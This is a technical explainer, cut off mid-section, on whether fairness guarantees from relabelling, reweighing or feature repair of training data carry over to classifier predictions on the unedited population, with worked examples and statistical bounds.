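# When a fairness guarantee on modified training data carries over to predictions on the original population

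## Training data, population and predictions: what has to carry over

Fairness preprocessing adjusts biased records before a decision rule is trained on them. Suppose an employer wants to train hiring software on years of applicant files, each recording whether the company hired the person. The company used to hire men more readily than women, and software trained on the unedited files would probably reproduce that preference. The employer therefore changes some of the recorded decisions, some of the applicants' other details, or the weight each file carries in training, until the files no longer favour men. It then trains the software in the ordinary way. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) similarly describes preprocessing as modifying sensitive attributes, other attributes or labels in the training data.

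Software trained on edited data will make decisions about next year's applicants, whose data nobody edits. If the edited data shows no gap between men and women, the fairness result transfers to the original population when the decisions about real applicants show no gap either. Those decisions are what count legally, and editing the training data is only a means of making them fair. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) reviews several anti-discrimination laws, including the US Equal Pay Act and the Australian Sex Discrimination Act, and points out that all of them prohibit discriminatory practices in the future.

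### Ten job applicants

Kamiran and Calders use a toy dataset of ten job applicants, five men and five women. The protected attribute C is sex, with values c+ for the favoured group (here men) and c- for the disfavoured group (women). The label L is the recorded decision, 1 for hired and 0 for rejected. The remaining attributes, Z, are ethnicity, highest degree and the type of job applied for.

| | Hired (L = 1) | Rejected (L = 0) | Share hired |
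|---|---|---|---|
| Men (c+) | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Women (c-) | 2 | 3 | 40% |

The risk difference is the rate of positive labels in c+ minus the rate in c-:

P(L = 1 | c+) − P(L = 1 | c-) = 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4

A risk difference of zero is called demographic parity. It can hide differences within subgroups. *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) includes a table in which 10 of 50 women and 15 of 75 men have high incomes, so the risk difference is zero. When the same people are split by employment sector, the share of women with high incomes is 22 percentage points higher than the share of men in one sector and 24 points lower in the other.

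A classifier, h, is a rule that takes C and Z and returns a predicted label. It can use C but does not have to, and Kamiran and Calders want a rule that does not use sex after training.

If we delete the sex column instead of editing the data, a rule learned from the data can still favor men, as the ten applicants show. All three applicants for education jobs are women, and the company rejected all three. It hired all four applicants for board positions, three of them men, and two of the three applicants for healthcare jobs. The rule "hire everyone except the education applicants" doesn't use sex, and it matches nine of the ten recorded decisions. Under this rule, all five men and two of the five women get jobs, a risk difference of 0.6, compared with 0.4 in the records. Job type is a proxy here, meaning an attribute in Z that is statistically associated with C.

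### A causal model of applicants and decisions

A table of counts describes records, but answering a question about future applicants also requires a description of the process that produces applicants and decisions, and of what changes in that process when software makes the decisions. *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2017) gives this description as a structural causal model. *Anti-discrimination learning* (Zhang and Wu, 2017) gives another reason to use a causal model, which is that discrimination is a causal claim and an association between sex and hiring does not establish it.

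A structural causal model is a list of equations, one for each observed variable. Each equation computes its variable from that variable's direct causes and from hidden factors outside the model, written u. For the employer, a simple version with four variables might look like this, with arrows running from cause to effect:

```
Sex ----> Job type ----> Hired
Sex -------------------> Hired
Degree ----------------> Hired

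sex:       c  = f_C(u_C)
job type:  z1 = f_1(c, u_1)
degree:    z2 = f_2(u_2)
hired:     l  = f_L(c, z1, z2, u_L)
```

The hidden factors vary from person to person. For example, u_1 might cover family expectations and u_L the hiring manager's mood that day. Drawing one set of hidden factors and working through the equations from top to bottom gives one applicant with one decision. Repeating this many times gives a population.

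An intervention, written do(C = c+), replaces the equation for C with the value c+ for everyone and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the employer's model, every applicant then chooses a job type as a man would, and the company treats every applicant as a man. The share hired under do(C = c+) minus the share hired under do(C = c-) is the total causal effect of sex on hiring.

The total effect of sex (C) on L generally differs from the difference in risk between the men and women who actually apply, because a third variable may influence both C and L. In this model no variable influences both, because none of the other variables causes sex. If the hidden factors are also independent of one another and the arrows form no loop, the total effect equals the risk difference. Zhang and colleagues adopt these conditions, so they can calculate the total effect from counts in the data.

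The total effect includes every route from C to L, and not everyone chooses to measure discrimination that way. *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2017) uses a loan example to separate three routes that the risk difference combines. Race may affect the loan decision directly, through the applicant's zip code, as in redlining, or through income. A lender can perhaps justify the income route, since it means refusing loans to people who earn little.

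### From the population to the edited data and back

Let M be the causal model of the real applicants and the company's real decisions. M is the original population, and its last equation, f_L, stands for the human hiring process. Nobody knows M in full. The employer has only D, a finite sample of records from M, so the risk difference in D will differ slightly from the one in M by chance alone.

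Once the software is running, the population follows a different model, M_h, which is M with the equation for L replaced by l = h(c, z). The software now makes the decision, but people still get their degrees and choose their job types through the same mechanisms as before. This builds in the usual machine learning assumption that future cases come from the same population as the training records.

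Editing turns D into D*, and the modified model M* is the causal model that would have generated D*. M* describes what the editing did, and no applicant comes from it. It differs from M wherever the edits changed the pattern in the records. For example, if an employer changes only the labels, M* has the same equations as M for sex, job type and degree, but a new equation for hiring.

People often confuse three risk differences. The first is in the data, and the employer finds it by counting recorded decisions (0.4 for the ten applicants). The second is in the predictions on the data. To find it, the employer replaces each recorded decision with the classifier's prediction, which gives a dataset that Zhang and colleagues write as D_h, and counts again. For the job-type rule, this gave 0.6 on the same ten people. The third is the risk difference in M_h, where the classifier's predictions are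 applied to the whole population, and it is the one that will affect women who apply next year.

The employer can edit the training data until the risk difference in D* is zero, and can count the predictions that h makes on D*. It can only estimate the risk difference in M_h, and for that it needs people whose records have not been edited. Kamiran and Calders define discrimination in a dataset separately from discrimination in a classifier's predictions. In their tests, they edited only the training records and evaluated on unmodified ones.

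### How the editing methods work

Massaging changes labels and nothing else. Kamiran and Calders introduced it in *Classifying without discriminating* (2009) as a way to reach an unbiased dataset with the least intrusive changes. A preliminary model, the ranker, first learns from D and gives each applicant a score, an estimated probability of being hired. The method then lists the rejected women from the highest score down and the hired men from the lowest score up, and changes labels in pairs: one woman from the top of her list becomes a hire, one man from the top of his becomes a rejection. The number of pairs it needs is

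risk difference × (number of men × number of women) / number of records

which for the ten applicants is 0.4 × 25 / 10 = 1. With naive Bayes (a simple probabilistic classifier) as the ranker, the rejected women score 40%, 2% and 2%, and the hired man with the weakest case scores 69%. So the woman at 40% and the man at 69% get new labels, and each group now has three hires out of five. Working in pairs keeps the total number of hires at six. Picking people near the border between hiring and rejection should cost little accuracy, since those were the doubtful cases anyway.

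Causal relabelling also changes the label, but it does so by altering the mechanism that generates it rather than individual records. In the version by Zhang and colleagues, an algorithm first learns a causal graph from D, with a probability table for each variable. The table for L gives the chance of a positive decision for every combination of L's direct causes. The method replaces only this table, using optimisation to find a new one that changes the joint distribution of all the variables as little as possible (in summed squared differences) while keeping both the direct effect of C on L and the indirect effect through attributes such as zip code within a threshold, for instance 0.05. It then generates a new dataset, D*, from the graph. The people in D* are therefore synthetic, but their C and Z are generated from the tables estimated from the original data. Like massaging, this method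 counts as relabelling.

Reweighing leaves every entry in every file as it was and gives the files unequal weights in training. The weight depends only on group and label:

W(c, l) = P(c) × P(l) / P(c, l)

The numerator is how often the combination would occur if group and label were independent, and the denominator is how often it does occur. Half of the ten applicants are women and 60% of all applicants were hired, so under independence 30% of the applicants would be hired women. The actual figure is 20%, so a hired woman gets the weight 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. A rejected woman gets 0.67, a hired man 0.75 and a rejected man 2. With these weights, both groups have a hiring rate of 60%. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, includes the method. The weights also affect Z. Three of the five women applied for education jobs and all three were rejected, so their share of the women's total weight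 falls from 60% to 40%.

For learning algorithms that cannot handle weights, Kamiran and Calders offer resampling, which duplicates some records and drops others until the proportions match those that weighting would give. One version, preferential sampling, again uses a ranker to find the borderline records. In their example of 40 people, 20 in each group, the disfavoured group has 8 positive and 12 negative labels and the favoured group has the reverse. If label were independent of group, each group would have 10 of each label. In the disfavoured group, the method drops the two rejected people closest to acceptance and duplicates the two accepted people closest to rejection. In the favoured group, it drops the two lowest-ranked accepted people and duplicates the two highest-ranked rejected people.

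Feature repair modifies Z. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) aim to make it impossible to tell from Z which group a person belongs to. For a numerical attribute such as a test score, they find each person's rank within their own group and replace the score with the one at that rank in a common "median" distribution, which lies between the groups' distributions. In their invented example, women average 550 on the SAT, a US college admission test, with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. The common distribution has a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A man with 500 points and a woman with 750 are each two standard deviations above their group's average, so both scores become 625. The repair preserves the order within each group and handles multiple attributes one at a time. Because a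 full repair can discard useful information, Feldman and colleagues also allow a partial one, which moves each score only a chosen fraction of the way.

Feature repair does not change C or L, so the gap in the recorded labels remains, and "clean" means something different than it does for the other methods. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) reports this gap for the Adult dataset, a standard set of US census records labelled by whether income exceeds $50,000. The risk difference was 0.195 before editing. Reweighing reduced it to zero, but feature repair left it at 0.195. The hope with feature repair is that a classifier given only the repaired Z will have no information it could use to treat the groups differently.

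### The assumption behind the editing

Preprocessing helps only if fair training data lead to fair predictions. Kamiran and Calders reasoned that if the training data contain no discrimination, the classifier's predictions will likely contain none either, or at least be "(more) discrimination-free". Zhang and colleagues call this the fundamental assumption of preprocessing and trace it to a 2009 conference paper by the same pair. The assumption still appears in recent papers. *The more the merrier* (2025), a study of credit scoring, introduces preprocessing with the idea that a classifier trained on unbiased data will not learn any discriminatory pattern. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) presents a causal variant, in which one transforms the data to resemble a fictitious fair world and then trains on them without any further fairness constraint.

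It was reasonable to expect that a model trained on data without discrimination would discriminate less. It was already widely accepted that a model trained on prejudiced decisions will tend to repeat them. A learning algorithm looks for the rule that disagrees least with its training labels, and Liu and colleagues note that a rule that agreed with all of them would have exactly the risk difference of the training data. According to statistical learning theory, what holds for a large sample usually also holds, within a margin, for the population it came from. Kamiran and Calders also qualified their claim with "likely" and "more", and treated it as something for experiments to confirm.

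But real classifiers make mistakes, and these can favour one group, so even fair training data can yield unfair predictions. Editing the sample creates a second problem. The argument from sample to population then leads from the edited sample D* to the population M* that it represents, but the classifier will decide about people from the original population M. Zhang and colleagues found that the assumption that fairness carries over to M can fail, and that it is better justified for relabelling than for reweighing or feature repair.

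## The proof that a guarantee on relabelled data carries over

In *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Prediction*, Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee for relabelling, where the employer edits only the recorded decisions. If the trained classifier's predictions show a small gap on the edited data, then with high probability they will also show a small gap among future applicants. Most of the proof is short arithmetic. Its weak point is the margin of error needed for the result to hold with high probability, which can be larger than the discrimination the employer set out to remove.

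Let RD be the risk difference. RD(D) is the gap in the recorded labels, RD(D_h) is the gap in the predictions for the same people, and RD(M_h) is the gap in the predictions for the whole population.

### The assumptions, and why the total effect equals the risk difference

Zhang and colleagues make three assumptions about M:

- There are no loops and no hidden common causes, such as an unrecorded family background that shapes both an applicant's choice of job and the hiring manager's opinion.
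- The total effect of C on L counts as discrimination. Zhang and colleagues chose it because it is the easiest to interpret and estimate.
- Nothing in the model causes C, and L causes nothing in the model.

Under do(c+), each person has attributes z with probability P(z | c+), and gets a positive decision with probability P(L = 1 | c+, z). Adding up over all values of z gives

P(L = 1 | do(c+)) = Σ P(z | c+) × P(L = 1 | c+, z) = P(L = 1 | c+)

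The second equality always holds, by the ordinary rule for averages, but the first needs the causal assumptions. Because nothing in the model causes C, the people who actually belong to c+ have the same distribution of decisions as the whole population would have under do(c+). Doing the same for c- and subtracting gives RD(M). The argument also works with h in place of the human decision, so RD(M_h) is the total effect of sex on the software's decisions.

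The assumption that L has no effects is needed because, without it, the software's future inputs might not resemble the records in D. Suppose Z included starting salary, which depends on whether the company hired the person. Replacing the hiring manager with software would then change Z too.

### From the sample to the population

The employer has only a sample, so the proof has to allow for chance. It does this with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent, bounded random numbers is likely to stray from its expected value. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form. For a group of n+ people, the chance that the observed rate of positive labels misses the true rate by x or more is at most 2 exp(−2n+x²). Zhang and colleagues apply this to each group, divide the permitted error t between the two, and get

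P(|RD(M) − RD(D)| > t) ≤ 4 exp(−(n+ × n- / n) × t²)

where n is the whole sample. With 6,750 people in c+ and 3,250 in c-, and a margin of t = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.017.

This calculation applies to the recorded labels and to any classifier that someone wrote down before seeing the data. A trained classifier is different. The learning algorithm picked h because of how it performed on these particular people, so h may treat the groups equally in D by luck. The proof therefore needs a uniform bound, one that holds at the same time for every classifier the algorithm could have picked. Call that set H and its size |H|. For a finite H, Zhang and colleagues give

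P(|RD(M_h) − RD(D_h)| > t) ≤ δ(t), with δ(t) = 4|H|² exp(−(n+ × n- / n) × t²)

If H is infinite, like the set of all linear rules on real-valued inputs, the usual measure of its richness is instead the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way.

### Error bias links the labels to the predictions

For any one person, the prediction minus the label is 1 if the classifier makes a false positive, −1 if it makes a false negative and 0 if it is right. Averaging over a group shows that its rate of positive predictions exceeds its rate of positive labels by exactly the share of false positives minus the share of false negatives. Subtracting the result for c- from the result for c+ gives

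RD(D_h) = RD(D) + EB(h, D)

where EB is the error bias. This identity needs no assumption about causes or sampling.

In the example of the ten applicants, the rule "hire everyone except the education applicants" made one mistake by hiring a man the company had rejected. That is one false positive among five men and no errors among the women, so the error bias is 0.2. Adding this to the 0.4 gap in the records gives 0.6, which matches the gap in the rule's predictions.

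Liu and colleagues similarly showed that a classifier trained on non-discriminatory data can discriminate after a single error. They also called the discrimination of an imperfect model "independent" of the discrimination in its training data, which is too strong because the error bias cannot exceed the sum of the two groups' error rates. For example, a classifier that misclassifies 2% of each group can change the risk difference by at most 4 percentage points.

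Putting the identity and the uniform bound together gives Theorem 1. With probability at least 1 − δ(t),

|RD(M_h)| ≤ |RD(D) + EB(h, D)| + t

The sum of the gap in the data and the imbalance in the classifier's errors between the groups therefore has to be small. Removing only one of the two is not enough. The sum can be small even when both are large, if the errors favour the group that the labels disfavour.

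### Why relabelling keeps the guarantee

For a classifier h trained on D*, Theorem 1 gives a guarantee about h applied to M*. We then need to determine when h applied to M* is the same as h applied to M.

If the edits touch only the labels, the two are identical, as the equations show:

| Equation for | M | M* after relabelling | M* with h | M with h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | f_C | f_C | f_C | f_C |
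| Other attributes | f_i | f_i | f_i | f_i |
| Label | f_L | f_L* | h | h |

M and M* differ only in the equation for L, and the classifier replaces exactly that equation. If the employer also edits job types, the second row changes in M* and the last two columns no longer match.

Corollary 1 follows. Let τ be the largest gap the employer will tolerate, and let h be a classifier trained on relabelled data D*. If |RD(D*) + EB(h, D*)| ≤ τ, then with probability at least 1 − δ(t) the gap in the population, |RD(M_h)|, is at most τ + t.

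The step through M* describes some relabelling methods poorly. An equation for L produces each person's label from that person's own attributes and hidden factors, but massaging ranks people against one another. A rejected woman's new label therefore depends on other people's records, so the labels in D* are not independent draws from any model.

The corollary still holds for demographic parity. By the error-bias identity, RD(D*) + EB(h, D*) is the gap in the predictions on D*, which is calculated from C, Z and h without using the labels. Relabelling leaves C and Z unchanged, so h makes the same predictions on D as on D*. The uniform bound covers every classifier in H, so it applies to h however the algorithm chose it. The proof requires only that C and Z are an unedited random sample from the population, so the employer could have relabelled people at random or by comparing them with the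 whole dataset.

The relabelling itself therefore contributes little to the guarantee. The condition in Corollary 1 is that the classifier's predictions on the training applicants show a small gap, and an employer could check this by counting, whatever labels the classifier was trained on. Relabelling can make a useful classifier more likely to meet the condition.

Causal relabelling creates synthetic people, so the C and Z in D* are sampled from an estimate of M. If the estimated graph or tables are wrong, the error carries over to the count on D*. The employer can avoid this by counting the predictions on the original records instead.

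### Clean labels with unfair predictions

A small example shows how large the error bias can be when the labels are perfectly clean. Let Z be a single yes-or-no attribute, say a professional certificate, which 60% of c+ and 40% of c- have. After relabelling, the share of positive labels in c+ is 0.7 among people with the certificate and 0.2 among those without. In c- the shares are 0.8 and 0.3. Both groups then average 0.5:

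c+: 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5
c-: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5

So RD(D*) is zero. The most accurate classifier predicts whichever label is more common among people with the same C and Z. That means a positive prediction for everyone with the certificate and a negative one for everyone without, in both groups. With 100 people in each group, the counts are:

| | People | Positive labels | Positive predictions | False positives | False negatives |
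|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c+, certificate | 60 | 42 | 60 | 18 | 0 |
| c+, no certificate | 40 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| c-, certificate | 40 | 32 | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| c-, no certificate | 60 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

The classifier accepts 60% of c+ and 40% of c-, a risk difference of 0.20. Its error bias is (0.18 − 0.08) − (0.08 − 0.18) = 0.20, so the errors account for the entire risk difference. The classifier makes 26 mistakes per 100 people in each group, but most are undeserved acceptances in c+ and undeserved rejections in c-.

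Relabelling compensated c- for having fewer certificates by raising its rates from 0.7 to 0.8 and from 0.2 to 0.3, compared with c+. But a classifier that must output yes or no rounds both 0.7 and 0.8 up to yes, and both 0.2 and 0.3 down to no, so the compensation disappears. This happens even though the classifier is given everyone's group, and a larger sample would not change it.

A classifier that accepted people at random, using the probabilities in the relabelled data, would keep the parity but agree with only 62% of the relabelled decisions instead of 74%. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) also distinguishes the data from the classifier. It treats demographic parity as a property of a particular fitted model and defines a different measure for the data, based on how likely each label is given the attributes.

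The same thing can happen with numerical predictions. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) measures discrimination as the mean error in one group minus the mean error in the other, which is the error bias for numbers. Its example is a line that predicts applicants' aptitude from the quality of their résumés. The best-fitting line overestimates low aptitudes and underestimates high ones. One group has lower aptitudes on average, so the line favours that group by 0.67 even with unlimited data.

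### The two-phase remedy

Zhang and colleagues propose fixing the labels first and the errors afterwards. In the first phase, the employer relabels D until |RD(D*)| ≤ τ. In the second, the employer trains h on D* and checks whether |RD(D*) + EB(h, D*)| ≤ τ. If the inequality fails, the employer randomly changes some of the classifier's predictions, with a different probability in each group. In their 2018 simulations, relabelling without this second phase left a gap above the threshold of 0.05.

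Their algorithm for the second phase, RandomFlip, works as follows. Subtract |RD(D*)| from τ to see how much error bias is tolerable, and allow each group half of that. If c+ has too many false positives relative to false negatives, turn a share p+ of its positive predictions into negative ones, where p+ lies between

(excess − allowance) / share of positive predictions in c+

and

excess / share of positive predictions in c+

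and "excess" is the share of false positives minus the share of false negatives. A group with too many false negatives gets the reverse treatment.

In the certificate example, τ = 0.05 gives each group an allowance of 0.025. The excess in c+ is 0.10 and 60% of its predictions are positive, so p+ must lie between 0.125 and 0.167. The same range applies to the negative predictions in c-. At the upper end of this range, both groups have an acceptance rate of 50%, and agreement with the relabelled decisions falls from 74% to 70%. At the lower end, a gap of 0.05 remains and agreement is 71%.

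The proof also covers the rule produced by random flipping, even though that rule was not in H. Turning a fixed share of a group's positive predictions into negative ones shrinks the sampling error in that group's acceptance rate by the same share, so the margin t for the original classifiers is still sufficient. The guarantee then applies to the average over the random flips, and results for an actual batch of applicants will vary around that average.

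The bigger practical difficulty is that the software must know an applicant's group to choose the flip probability. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* points out that new applicants' résumés will probably not list gender or ethnicity. Even when they do, two people whose résumés differ only in sex can get different answers. Kamiran and Calders wanted a rule that does not use sex after training, so this method does not meet their aim.

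Predicting without C can substantially reduce agreement with the relabelled decisions. In the certificate example, a rule that uses only Z accepts people who have the certificate with probability a and people who lack it with probability b. Its risk difference is 0.2 × (a − b), which is zero only if the rule ignores the certificate. If the groups are equally large, such a rule agrees with half of the relabelled decisions. Allowing a risk difference of 0.05 raises the agreement to 56%, compared with 71% for the flipping rule that uses C.

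Zhang and colleagues kept RandomFlip simple because they wanted to test their theorem. They suggest that employers could adapt existing methods for balancing errors, such as the one in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). That method also leaves training unchanged and adjusts the finished predictions while losing as little usefulness as possible.

Correcting a finished classifier does not always work well, though. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017), which defines discrimination through error rates, gives an example where H includes an almost perfect non-discriminatory rule, but training for accuracy alone and correcting the result afterwards leaves the employer with a classifier no better than chance. The paper therefore recommends building the constraint into training, then using additional records for a randomised correction.

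### How large the margin of error is

Suppose again that D has 6,750 people in c+ and 3,250 in c-, and that each person has ten binary inputs, sex and nine others. The inputs have 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations. If the learning algorithm can assign either class to each combination, H contains 2^1024 classifiers, a number with 309 digits. On average, fewer than ten people share a combination, so some of these classifiers will fit chance patterns in the sample for almost every combination.

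With Zhang and colleagues' formula for δ(t), 95% confidence requires a margin of t = 0.81. That is about twice the gap of 0.4 among the ten applicants, and it is large for a risk difference, which cannot exceed 1.

Part of this is avoidable, because the square in |H|² is unnecessary. The standard method for a finite set of classifiers is the union bound, where the chance that at least one classifier is off by more than t is at most the sum of the chances for each. *A Statistical Learning Theory Approach for Uncertain Linear and Bilinear Matrix Inequalities* (Chamanbaz, Dabbene and colleagues, 2013) likewise describes the finite case as repeated use of Hoeffding's inequality. The union bound gives a factor of |H| in each group, and adding the two groups' failure probabilities gives 4|H|. The published formula is still valid, since a larger failure probability is a weaker claim, but without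 the square the margin is 0.57.

The treatment of the two groups is also wasteful. Hoeffding's 1963 paper contains a bound for the difference between two averages, which JanO, in *Hoeffding inequality for the difference of two sample means?*, quotes while asking how it follows from the basic inequality. It follows from the general form if we treat the risk difference as one sum. Each person in c+ can move it by at most 1/n+ and each person in c- by at most 1/n-. The squares of these ranges add up to 1/n+ + 1/n-, so the chance of missing by t or more in either direction is at most

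2 exp(−2 × (n+ × n- / n) × t²)

For one classifier fixed in advance and t = 0.05, this is about 0.00003, compared with 0.017 in Zhang and colleagues' version. With all 2^1024 classifiers, the margin falls from 0.57 to 0.40.

For an infinite H, the published formula errs in the other direction, giving a stronger bound than the theorem it relies on. For each group, Zhang and colleagues use a failure probability of 4(2en+/d)^d × exp(−2n+t²), where d is the VC dimension and e is Euler's number, and they cite a 1998 book by Vladimir Vapnik. Chamanbaz and colleagues state the theorem in that book with exp(−Nε²), where N is the sample size and ε the margin. This exponent is half as large, and the theorem also has a small extra factor of exp(2ε).

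The difference matters somewhat in practice. For linear rules on ten inputs, which have a VC dimension of 11, the margin is 0.21 with the published formula and 0.29 with the weaker exponent.

Other versions of the theorem have different constants. An appendix to *Joint fixed-rate universal lossy coding and identification of continuous-alphabet memoryless sources* gives a classical version with the exponent −nε²/32, which would make the margin for linear rules greater than 1.6, too large to be useful. *A uniform relative deviation inequality for VC-subgraph classes* (2026) proves a bound whose margin shrinks when positive predictions are rare. When the sample overstates a rule's true acceptance rate, this bound improves on the theorem in Vapnik's book if the rate in the sample is below about one quarter.

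| Classifiers covered | Bound | Margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One, fixed in advance | Zhang and colleagues | 0.045 |
| One, fixed in advance | Hoeffding, difference of two averages | 0.029 |
| All rules on ten binary inputs | Zhang and colleagues | 0.81 |
| All rules on ten binary inputs | The same without the square | 0.57 |
| All rules on ten binary inputs | Hoeffding, difference of two averages | 0.40 |
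| Linear rules on ten inputs | Zhang and colleagues | 0.21 |
| Linear rules on ten inputs | Vapnik, as Chamanbaz and colleagues state it | 0.29 |

These are worst-case figures, and typical errors are much smaller. In the 2018 simulations, the average gaps among the training people and in the population differed by less than 0.01, even with 500 records. But an employer can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular classifier is typical. The employer would need about 1.3 million records, with the same split between the groups, to reduce the margin for all rules on ten binary inputs to 0.05, without the square.

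### Why an audit on fresh records does better

The employer can get a much tighter guarantee by testing the finished classifier on people whose records were not used to train it. Because h does not depend on their records, the simple form of Hoeffding's inequality applies, and the bound no longer includes |H|. About 1,476 fresh records from each group are enough to estimate RD(M_h) to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

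A cruder calculation estimates each group's rate separately. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) gives the sample size for one rate as ln(2/δ)/(2ε²), where ε is the margin and δ the chance of failure. Estimating each rate to within 0.025, with a 2.5% chance of failure for each, takes 3,506 people per group.

The records must be unedited, but they don't need labels. The risk difference of the predictions depends only on each applicant's group and the software's prediction, so the employer can run the test on new applicants before anyone has decided about them, provided it knows their groups. Testing on a part of D set aside before editing and training works equally well.

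Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, treat this test as the baseline for a regulator who audits a company's classifier, and say it needs on the order of 1/ε² queries. They also describe how a company could undermine it. Suppose that one group always gets negative answers, that the other consists of 2n equally common types of people, and that the company can label those types however it likes. An auditor who checks n of the types gets an accurate estimate for the current classifier. The company can then change its answers for the other n types and move the risk difference by up to one half, without contradicting any answer the auditor saw.

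If the audit must also protect against such a swap, the bound on the number of queries depends on |H| again, because the audit has to cover classifiers the company has not yet deployed. Yan and Zhang prove that their best deterministic procedure needs at most on the order of ln|H|/ε² queries.

An honest employer can run into a milder version of this problem. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies firms that retrain a model many times with different random seeds and deploy the one with the smallest measured gap. That model's measured gap will tend to be smaller than its true gap, because the firm selected it partly on chance results in the test data. In the paper's credit and housing datasets, after about 60 models, each additional one brought an improvement of only hundredths of a percent.

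If an employer uses the 1,476 records per group to choose among 60 classifiers it trained on other data, the union bound raises the margin from 0.05 to about 0.073. Testing only the chosen classifier on a separate set of records of the same size would bring the margin back to 0.05.

### When the protected attribute has causes of its own

Sex has no causes in the employer's model, but some protected attributes do. In an example where C is religion, region of birth influences both a person's religion and the classifier's decision. Half of the population comes from region A, where 80% of people belong to c+, and half from region B, where 20% do. The classifier accepts 70% of applicants from A and 30% from B, whatever their religion.

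Religion then has no effect on the decision. Yet the acceptance rate is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 for c+ and 0.38 for c-, a risk difference of 0.24. Theorem 1 and Corollary 1 still hold for the risk difference, because the sampling argument and the error-bias identity don't depend on what causes C. But the risk difference no longer measures the total effect of C. An employer could make the risk difference zero by accepting 58% of c+ in A and 18% in B, and 82% of c- in A and 42% in B. Within each region, the acceptance rate for c+ would then be 24 points lower than for c- because of religion.

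Zhang and colleagues write that their assumption about C is easy to relax. If the records include the causes of C, the employer can compare the two religions within each region and average the differences, weighting each region by its share of the population. The error-bias identity still holds if the employer calculates the error bias in the same way. The margin of error grows because it now depends on the number of people of each religion in each region, which may be small. If the records omit the region, and the region affects the decision through other attributes such as the applicant's school, the employer may not be able to calculate the total effect from the data.

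## Why changing attributes or sample weights breaks the proof, and what restores it

Relabelling does not change C or Z, so the people in the edited data still resemble next year's applicants. Feature repair changes people's attributes, and reweighing makes some people count more than others, so M* differs from M in more than the equation for the label. Replacing that equation with the classifier h removes only that difference, so h applied to M* is no longer the same model as h applied to M. Theorem 1 still holds, but it bounds the risk difference in M* rather than in M, the model that describes the applicants.

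Zhang and colleagues conclude that a result on such training data does not apply to predictions about new people. They count reweighing among the methods that modify attributes other than the label. Reweighing leaves every entry unchanged, but the weights change how common each combination of attributes is in a group, and the group's acceptance rate depends on this.

### A repaired test score

Suppose Z is a single test score. Men's scores are spread evenly from 50 to 100 and women's from 40 to 90. Feature repair maps both groups to the distribution halfway between them, which runs from 45 to 95, and keeps each person's rank within their group. Every man loses 5 points and every woman gains 5. A classifier trained on the repaired scores accepts everyone who scores at least 70.

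| | Range of scores | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Men, repaired | 45–95 | 50% |
| Women, repaired | 45–95 | 50% |
| Men, raw | 50–100 | 60% |
| Women, raw | 40–90 | 40% |

The risk difference is zero in M* and 0.2 in M, even though the classifier does not use sex and the example involves no sampling error. Any cut-off from 50 to 90 would produce the same discrepancy.

The condition in Corollary 1 can hold despite this problem. Suppose the company used to hire everyone with a raw score of at least 70. The labels then have a risk difference of 0.2, and the repair does not change them. On the repaired scores, the classifier rejects men with raw scores between 70 and 75, whom the company hired, and accepts women with raw scores between 65 and 70, whom the company rejected. These are 10% of the men and 10% of the women, so the error bias is −0.2. The error bias and the risk difference in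 the labels sum to zero, so the condition holds. But when the software receives raw scores, it repeats all of the company's old decisions, so its predictions also have a risk difference of 0.2.

The discrepancy is much larger in the invented SAT scores that Feldman and colleagues use to illustrate the repair. A rule that accepts scores above 475, the average of both groups after the repair, accepts half of each group on the repaired scores but 77% of the women and 7% of the men on the raw scores.

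### Reweighed records

The example for reweighing has two groups of equal size, c+ and c-. In the records, 60% of c+ and 40% of c- have positive labels. In both groups, a yes-or-no attribute Z is 1 for 80% of the people with positive labels and 20% of those with negative labels.

The reweighing formula gives a weight of 0.83 to positive records in c+ and 1.25 to negative ones. In c- it is the other way round. Positive labels then make up half of each group's weight. The rule "accept if Z = 1" accepts 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% of each group, with 10% false positives and 10% false negatives in both. The risk difference in the labels is zero and so is the error bias. In the population, where each person counts once, the rule's acceptance rates are

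c+: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56
c-: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44

and the risk difference is 0.12.

"Accept if Z = 1" is the most accurate rule on both the reweighed and the original records. A learning algorithm that maximizes accuracy would therefore return the same classifier with or without the weights, so the reweighing here affects only the measurement.

The risk difference is lower on reweighed data than in the population if, in both groups, the classifier accepts people with positive labels more often than people with negative ones, as a useful classifier does. The weights reduce the share of positive labels in the favoured group (c+) and raise it in the disfavoured group (c-). The acceptance rate measured on reweighed data is therefore too low for c+ and too high for c-.

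Reweighing also changes the measured risk difference for the ten job applicants. For the rule "hire everyone except the education applicants", it is 0.6 on the original records but 0.4 on the reweighed ones, where the education applicants make up less of the women's weight.

### How large the discrepancy can be

The discrepancy depends on how much the editing changed the attributes within each group. A suitable measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of values. For group c it is

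TV(c) = ½ Σ |P(z | c) − P*(z | c)|

where P refers to M, P* to M*, and the sum runs over all values of z.

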